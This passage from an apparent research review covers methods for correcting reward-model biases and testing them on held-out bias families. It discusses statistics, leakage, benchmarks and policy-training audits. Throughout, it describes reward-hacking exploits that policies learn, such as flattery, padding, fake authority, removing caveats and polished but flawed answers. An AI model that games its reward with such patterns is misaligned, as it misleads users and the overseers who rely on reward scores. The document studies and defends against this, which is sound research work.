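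Dynalize can penalise a pattern only after it has appeared in several responses. Replies opening with "Okay" spread just as they did under ordinary training until a penalty covered them. A judge also has to check every training response. The reward model keeps its faults, so anyone who later uses it without the penalties will face the same exploits. Retraining the reward model takes longer, but others can then use it without a penalty list.

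Developers could use penalties to protect the current policy, then retrain the reward model before training the next policy. *CoRe* (2026) merges these steps for video generation by continually refitting the reward model to the generator's current samples.

### When to stop

Developers can reasonably stop when a search finds nothing only if they know what it could have found. *P2Patch* (2026), a method for repairing software, takes such a result to mean only that no further attack succeeded within the budget. It then measures security with separate tests that were not used in the repair.

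If an attack fails in all of n independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Bukharin and colleagues used 128 test prompts, so if an attack failed on every one, the upper limit would be 2.3%. Getting the limit below 1% takes about 300 failures without a success. This calculation covers only the same attack on the same kinds of prompt, so developers should also try different search methods, including at least one adapted to the latest correction.

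The most relevant test is to train a fresh policy for longer than planned, perhaps twice as long, and have the judge rate its responses throughout. The reward model doesn't need to withstand unlimited optimisation. If quality stays high well beyond the planned length, and the remaining exploits are too small to matter, another round is hard to justify. In the 1/k example, the tenth round only reduces the best exploit from 10% to 9.1% of its original size.

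The judge's errors also limit this test. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that a policy and a reward model that adapt to each other can settle on a form of reward hacking that is harder to detect. Having people check a sample of the final responses would help, particularly if a language model provided the labels in earlier rounds.

Developers should also record which exploits come back. If an old exploit returns at full strength, its correction failed, and developers need to rebuild the training pairs before another round. If new exploits keep appearing but are getting smaller, the loop is making progress. If they are just as large after several rounds, further rounds are unlikely to help, and developers would do better to use penalties, strengthen the KL penalty or train the policy for less time. They should also decide in advance how much ordinary accuracy may fall, and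 return to the previous reward model if a round exceeds that limit.

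## Testing on kinds of bias that training never saw

Nobody can write a test for a bias that nobody has thought of. Researchers can instead leave some known biases out of a method's training and check whether it corrects them anyway. This works only if the training doesn't include those biases in another form. A method trained on padded answers, for example, may do well on repetitive ones only because the two biases are the same.

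### Holding out whole families

A held-out bias family is a group of related biases that researchers exclude from the training data, the search and every choice of settings. They hold out whole families instead of single biases because related biases overlap. For example, verbosity, repetition and restating the question all make a response longer, so a reward model that learns to resist one will partly resist the others.

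With six families of bias, researchers correct the reward model six times, leaving out a different family each time and testing the corrected model on that family. They also need two models for comparison. One is trained on all six families, to show how much improvement was possible, and the other on the same number of ordinary preference pairs, to show how much comes from extra data alone. He and colleagues included a control of the second kind and found that ordinary pairs produced most of the gain on one benchmark.

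The numbers in the following table are invented. Each is the percentage of 200 pairs in which the reward model scores the better response higher:

| Family | Original model | Trained on all six families | Trained on the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and repetition | 58 | 78 | 70 |
| Formatting | 61 | 80 | 68 |
| Flattery and agreement | 64 | 79 | 65 |
| Confidence and false authority | 66 | 81 | 71 |
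| Garbled text | 70 | 86 | 69 |
| Answering a different question | 62 | 76 | 64 |
| Average | 63.5 | 80.0 | 67.8 |

The average gain is 16.5 points on families of bias the model has trained on and 4.3 points on families it hasn't, so about a quarter of the improvement seems to carry over to new families.

With 200 pairs, an accuracy of 70% has a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or about 6 points. Comparing two models pair by pair is usually more precise than comparing their overall accuracies. The 7-point gain on formatting means that 14 more pairs went from wrong to right than from right to wrong. If 30 pairs went from wrong to right and 16 from right to wrong, the margin of error on the gain is 1.96 × √46 / 200, or 6.6 points, so the gain is barely distinguishable from zero.

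Testing more pairs would narrow these margins but would not settle whether the method transfers to new families, because six families provide only six observations. The gains of 12, 7, 1, 5, −1 and 2 points have a standard deviation of 4.7, so the 95% confidence interval for their average is −0.6 to 9.3. Treating all 1,200 pairs as independent would give a margin of only 3.8 points and make the average gain look reliable. Even the six results are not fully independent, since any two training runs share four families.

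The largest gains in the table are for length and formatting. These two families are also the most closely related, because adding headings and bullet points usually makes a response longer. The other four gains average only 1.75 points. A more careful test would merge length and formatting into one family.

Each family also needs pairs in which the feature belongs to the better response. Sun and colleagues compared SteerRM with a cruder edit that subtracts the average internal difference between Markdown and plain text. On one Skywork model, the crude edit raised accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard split, where the wrong answer has the richer style, from 47.3% to 81.5%, while SteerRM reached only 56.5%. But the crude edit also cut accuracy from 88.9% to 20.8% on the Easy split, where the right answer has the richer style, and from 74.9% to 54.0% when both answers had the same style. It had mostly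 replaced a preference for rich formatting with a preference for plain text, yet on a test with only Hard pairs it would have scored far higher than SteerRM.

Shinoda and colleagues split RewardBench in a similar way, into pairs where the preferred response had more of a feature and pairs where it had less. On the pairs where it had less, their edit improved accuracy for length and exclamation marks but lowered it for paragraphs, which they had also targeted. A method can therefore fail on a bias it was built to correct, so researchers need to report results for each bias separately before averaging them.

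### How held-out biases leak into training

Matching the lengths of two responses does not fully separate one family of biases from another. In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) built pairs of good and bad answers to questions about law, policy and compliance. The bad answers were about as long as the good ones, with an average word-count ratio of 1.01. In eight reward models, they found a direction for each kind of exploit they wanted to correct. They compared each one with a general style direction, calculated from the difference between the longest and shortest quarters of good answers. The average cosine similarity was 0.40, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Exploits as different as fake authority and missing caveats can therefore share a component of style.

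Researchers can look for related families of bias by training on one family at a time and measuring the effect on each of the others. If training on flattery improves accuracy on false confidence as much as on flattery itself, the two belong in the same family.

The language model that writes the training edits is another source of leakage, because it has already learned about the common biases. When asked for a wrong answer that looks convincing, it may add length, confident wording and invented sources without being told to. Researchers can check for this by running a detector for each held-out feature over the finished training pairs. If invented sources appear three times as often in rejected responses as in chosen ones, the pairs already train the reward model against false authority. An arbitrary planted bias, such as a bonus for naming a vegetable, is much easier to keep out of the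 training data.

Ordinary preference data can also train a model against biases that a test treats as unseen. According to Wang et al., the Skywork collection includes pairs from OffsetBias, a dataset built by other researchers to counter style bias. He et al. used Skywork's preference data as the base for their corrections. If their control pairs also came from it, the control included some debiasing data, which would make the targeted pairs look less useful than they were.

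Choosing settings on the test benchmark inflates the result even when no test item enters the training data. Suppose researchers compare 20 checkpoints, each with a true accuracy of 70%, on 200 pairs. If the measurement errors were independent, the highest-scoring checkpoint would appear about 6 points better than it is. The real inflation is usually smaller because every checkpoint is tested on the same pairs, but it can still exceed the gain researchers hope to detect.

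SteerRM improved more on RM-Bench Hard when Sun and colleagues used pairs from RM-Bench itself to choose which formatting features it would suppress. It gained 13.2 points with 500 RM-Bench pairs and 9.2 with 500 separately written pairs. Seven of the ten selected features were the same in both cases. The extra 4 points may not all be leakage, since RM-Bench's pairs could also be better examples of formatting, but only the 9.2-point gain estimates performance on new data.

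### What five benchmarks can test

No benchmark is held out in itself. It depends on what a method's developers trained on, searched for and used to choose their settings:

| Benchmark | What it varies | Methods for which it is not fully held out |
|---|---|---|
| reWordBench | 23 kinds of alteration that should not change which response is better | Adv-RM, whose developers chose checkpoints on RewardBench, the source of the items |
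| RM-Bench | Length and Markdown | SteerRM, DynaCF, BiasReducer, patterning, HARVE |
| RewardBench 2 | The quality of the answers | Patterning |
| RewardHackBench | Fake authority, broken reasoning, sycophancy, off-topic answers, polished but flawed writing | HARVE, except for off-topic answers and polished writing |
| JudgeBiasBench | 12 kinds of bias, from length to race | Bias-aware training by its own developers, and BiasReducer for the attributes it edits |

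RewardHackBench, which Liu and colleagues released with HARVE, is the easiest of the five to divide into families. It has 1,203 pairs covering 13 kinds of exploit in five categories. Two New York lawyers wrote or revised the professional questions and good answers, and GPT-5 mini turned each good answer into an exploit. Three law students then reviewed the 784 resulting pairs. The other 419 pairs come from RewardBench and cover off-topic answers and polished but flawed writing.

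On the 967 pairs that Liu and colleagues kept for testing, eight open reward models preferred the good answer 67.5 to 84.1% of the time. Some did much worse on particular exploits. A 3-billion-parameter model scored 74.2% overall but only 21.4% when the exploit was to remove appropriate caveats.

JudgeBiasBench is larger, with 4,504 pairs. Nine of its 12 kinds of bias and 3,004 of its pairs apply to reward models that score one response at a time. Two doctoral students checked 100 of the rewritten pairs and agreed that 95 contained the intended feature and 97 kept the original order of quality. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, adding a bias reversed 11.4% of correct verdicts for each of two Skywork-V2 models and 20.6% to 26.6% for five other reward models.

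The 624 pairs on gender and race could serve as a held-out family of biases for testing methods aimed at style. In these pairs, the better response begins with an added statement such as "I am a woman". For one AllenAI model, statements about race reversed 55% of correct verdicts. Some of these reversals may have little to do with race, because a false claim by an AI model about itself also makes the answer worse. A control with an equally irrelevant statement, such as "I am from Ohio", would help to separate racial bias from a penalty for the false claim.

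RM-Bench writes a right and a wrong answer in three styles each and compares every right version with every wrong one, which gives nine comparisons per original pair. On the Hard split, the eight models that Liu and colleagues tested had average accuracies between 44.4% and 69.4%, so rich style still often outweighs correctness. But the benchmark covers only two biases, and many developers have already targeted both. It would still be a held-out test for a method that had corrected only sycophancy.

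RewardBench 2 can show whether a correction has damaged a reward model's general ability, but a higher score does not mean that any particular bias is gone. Wang and colleagues' uncorrected reward models scored 77.4% on this benchmark with 9 billion parameters and 79.4% with 27 billion.

The reWordBench benchmark is a reasonable test of transfer for every Crome variant except the one trained on paraphrases, because some of its 23 alterations are rewordings. Developers should report results for each alteration separately, since a few can dominate the average, as they did in Crome's comparison with RRM.

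### How much improvement has carried over

HARVE comes close to a held-out-family test. For each reward model, Liu and colleagues chose the three or four kinds of professional exploit on which it did worst. From the pairs that had fooled the model, they estimated an internal direction for each exploit, then reduced the final layer's sensitivity to all those directions at once. They estimated no directions from off-topic answers or polished writing. The table averages their results over the eight reward models:

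| Kind of exploit | Original accuracy (%) | After the edit (%) | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted professional exploits | 62.3 | 86.2 | 63% |
| Off-topic answers | 66.8 | 72.5 | 17% |
| Polished but flawed writing | 79.8 | 78.7 | None |

A model with 80% accuracy has less room to improve than one with 60%, and measuring the share of errors removed accounts for this. By this measure, accuracy on off-topic answers improved about a quarter as much as accuracy on the targeted exploits, and two of the eight models accounted for three quarters of the off-topic improvement. Liu and colleagues write that every model improved on untargeted exploits, but their detailed results show that three got worse.

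The held-out categories also differ from the targeted ones in topic and in who wrote them. A direction that HARVE learned from legal answers might fail on everyday questions even if the bias were the same. Researchers could separate the effect of a new kind of bias from the effect of a new topic or author by also holding out one kind of legal exploit and testing the edit on it.

Zhou and colleagues' training experiments support the same conclusion. They had GPT-4o write bad answers that displayed the 12 biases in their own benchmark, and trained a reward model based on Qwen2.5-7B to score these below good answers. The share of correct verdicts that a bias could reverse fell from 33.3% to 14.4%. With the same loss but with OffsetBias data, which wasn't designed around those biases, it fell only to 29.6%, about a fifth of the improvement. The two datasets differ in other ways, so this is only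 a rough measure of transfer.

The matched data also seems to have taught the model to treat the added features as signs of a bad answer instead of ignoring them. After training on it, the model was right on 75.9% of the original pairs and 77.7% of the biased ones, whereas a model that ignored the features should do about equally well on both. A version with a different loss, which compares the good answer with several bad ones at once, had a larger gap, scoring 75.5% and 80.5%. This habit raises accuracy on the benchmark and is never penalised, because a feature such as length or flattery always appears in the worse response.

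The RewardHackBench results of He and colleagues are harder to interpret. They trained on pairs targeting six biases that their explainer had found, including padding and polished wording. Two of the three reward models scored higher after this training than after control training on ordinary pairs, by 3.5 and 4.9 points on off-topic answers and by 4.3 and 5.0 points on broken reasoning. Neither flaw resembles the six biases. Scores fell slightly on polished but flawed writing, the category most similar to them. These differences amount to between 1 and 11 pairs per category, so they are weak evidence either way.

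The ordinary pairs had a much larger effect, raising accuracy on off-topic answers from 53.5% to 69.5% for one model and from 47.4% to 69.5% for another. Without the control, He and colleagues could easily have credited this improvement to their bias descriptions, which never mention off-topic answers.

Wang and colleagues' patterning study reweights preference pairs to change a reward model's losses on RM-Bench. It used either three targets, the Easy, Normal and Hard splits, or fifteen, the same splits in each of five subject areas. For the 9-billion-parameter model, the changes in percentage points were:

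| Targets | RM-Bench Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +14.2 | −0.4 | −1.4 |
| 15 | +10.2 | +1.7 | −4.3 |

Correcting the targeted biases did not help with other biases. Wang and colleagues also used the weights to train three other models, and RewardBench 2 scores fell by 0.6 to 6.5 points across all four models and both sets of targets. They had consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing the targets and the strength of the reweighting, so they call it a validation set instead of a held-out test. Using it this way should have raised the scores, so the consistent decline is more convincing. However, RewardBench 2 mainly measures general ability, so the decline shows a drawback of the correction but provides little evidence about other biases.

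Even within RM-Bench, the improvement was uneven. With three targets, accuracy on Hard pairs rose by 36.0 points for chat but only 0.3 for code. The weights also seem to have corrected for length more than for formatting. Pairs whose chosen response had fewer bullet points and headings tended to get higher weights, but this pattern nearly vanished among pairs of similar length.

Sun and colleagues report that SteerRM generalises to politeness. When GPT-4.1 mini added polite phrases to the wrong answers in 200 maths and code pairs, a reward model's accuracy fell from 65.5% to 61.0%, and SteerRM restored it to 66.0%. But they had first written new pairs that differed in politeness and used them to find new features to suppress. This shows that developers can reuse the procedure once they have named another bias. It doesn't show whether suppressing the formatting features also reduces a preference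 for politeness. Sun and colleagues could check this by running the same test with those features.

### Training a policy on the corrected model

Even a family of biases kept well hidden from training is tested on fixed responses, and Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score on fixed responses can rule out bias substitution. So researchers also have to train policies, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge they did not do with HARVE.

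As before, the test compares policies trained on the original reward model with policies trained on the corrected one, using several random seeds for each. Researchers should compare them at equal KL divergence from the starting model, because otherwise a correction that only shrinks the scores can look like resistance to reward hacking. At regular intervals, a judge compares the policies' responses to new prompts without knowing which policy wrote them.

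The judge should not have helped label, edit or filter the training data. *Judging the Judges* is a useful precedent because its five judges come from four providers, which lets researchers measure whether a judge favours text from its own model family. Researchers should also test the judge on the held-out families of bias before relying on it. If it prefers the flattering version of a wrong answer in 30% of pairs, people will have to check the policies' responses for flattery.

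A judge can miss a habit that looks harmless in any single response, such as mentioning goblins. Researchers can find such habits without a list by counting how many responses from each policy contain each word and short phrase, with separate counts for openings and endings. Suppose each policy answers 2,000 prompts, and a phrase appears in 20 responses from the policy trained on the original reward model and 90 from the one trained on the corrected model. The phrase deserves a closer look, but testing 50,000 phrases at the usual 5% level would flag about 2,500 by chance. Researchers can avoid most of these false alarms by finding candidates on half the prompts and confirming them on the other half. Including the starting model in the comparison can also reveal habits that both trained policies have picked up, which comparing only those two would miss.

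A language model can look for patterns of meaning that word counts miss, such as praise in many different wordings. It reads samples from two policies and proposes a description of how they differ. Another model then uses the description to guess which policy wrote each response in 200 new pairs. Random guessing would score 50%, give or take about 7 points, so a score of 60% or more means the description captures a real difference. Researchers can then use counterfactual pairs to test whether the corrected reward model favours the pattern, and ask the judge whether the pattern makes responses worse.

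### A checklist for published claims

These questions help in judging a claim that a method handles unnamed biases:

- Did the researchers hold out whole families, and keep them out of the search and the choice of settings as well as the training data?
- Did anyone check the training edits and the ordinary preference data for held-out features?
- Does the paper give results for each family, including pairs in which the feature belongs to the better response?
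- How much of the gain remains after comparison with a model trained on the same number of ordinary pairs?
- How many families does the claim rest on, and does the margin of error reflect that number or only the number of pairs?
- Did a policy trained on the corrected reward model produce better responses according to a judge that had no role in the correction?
- Did anyone look for new habits in that policy's responses without starting from a list?
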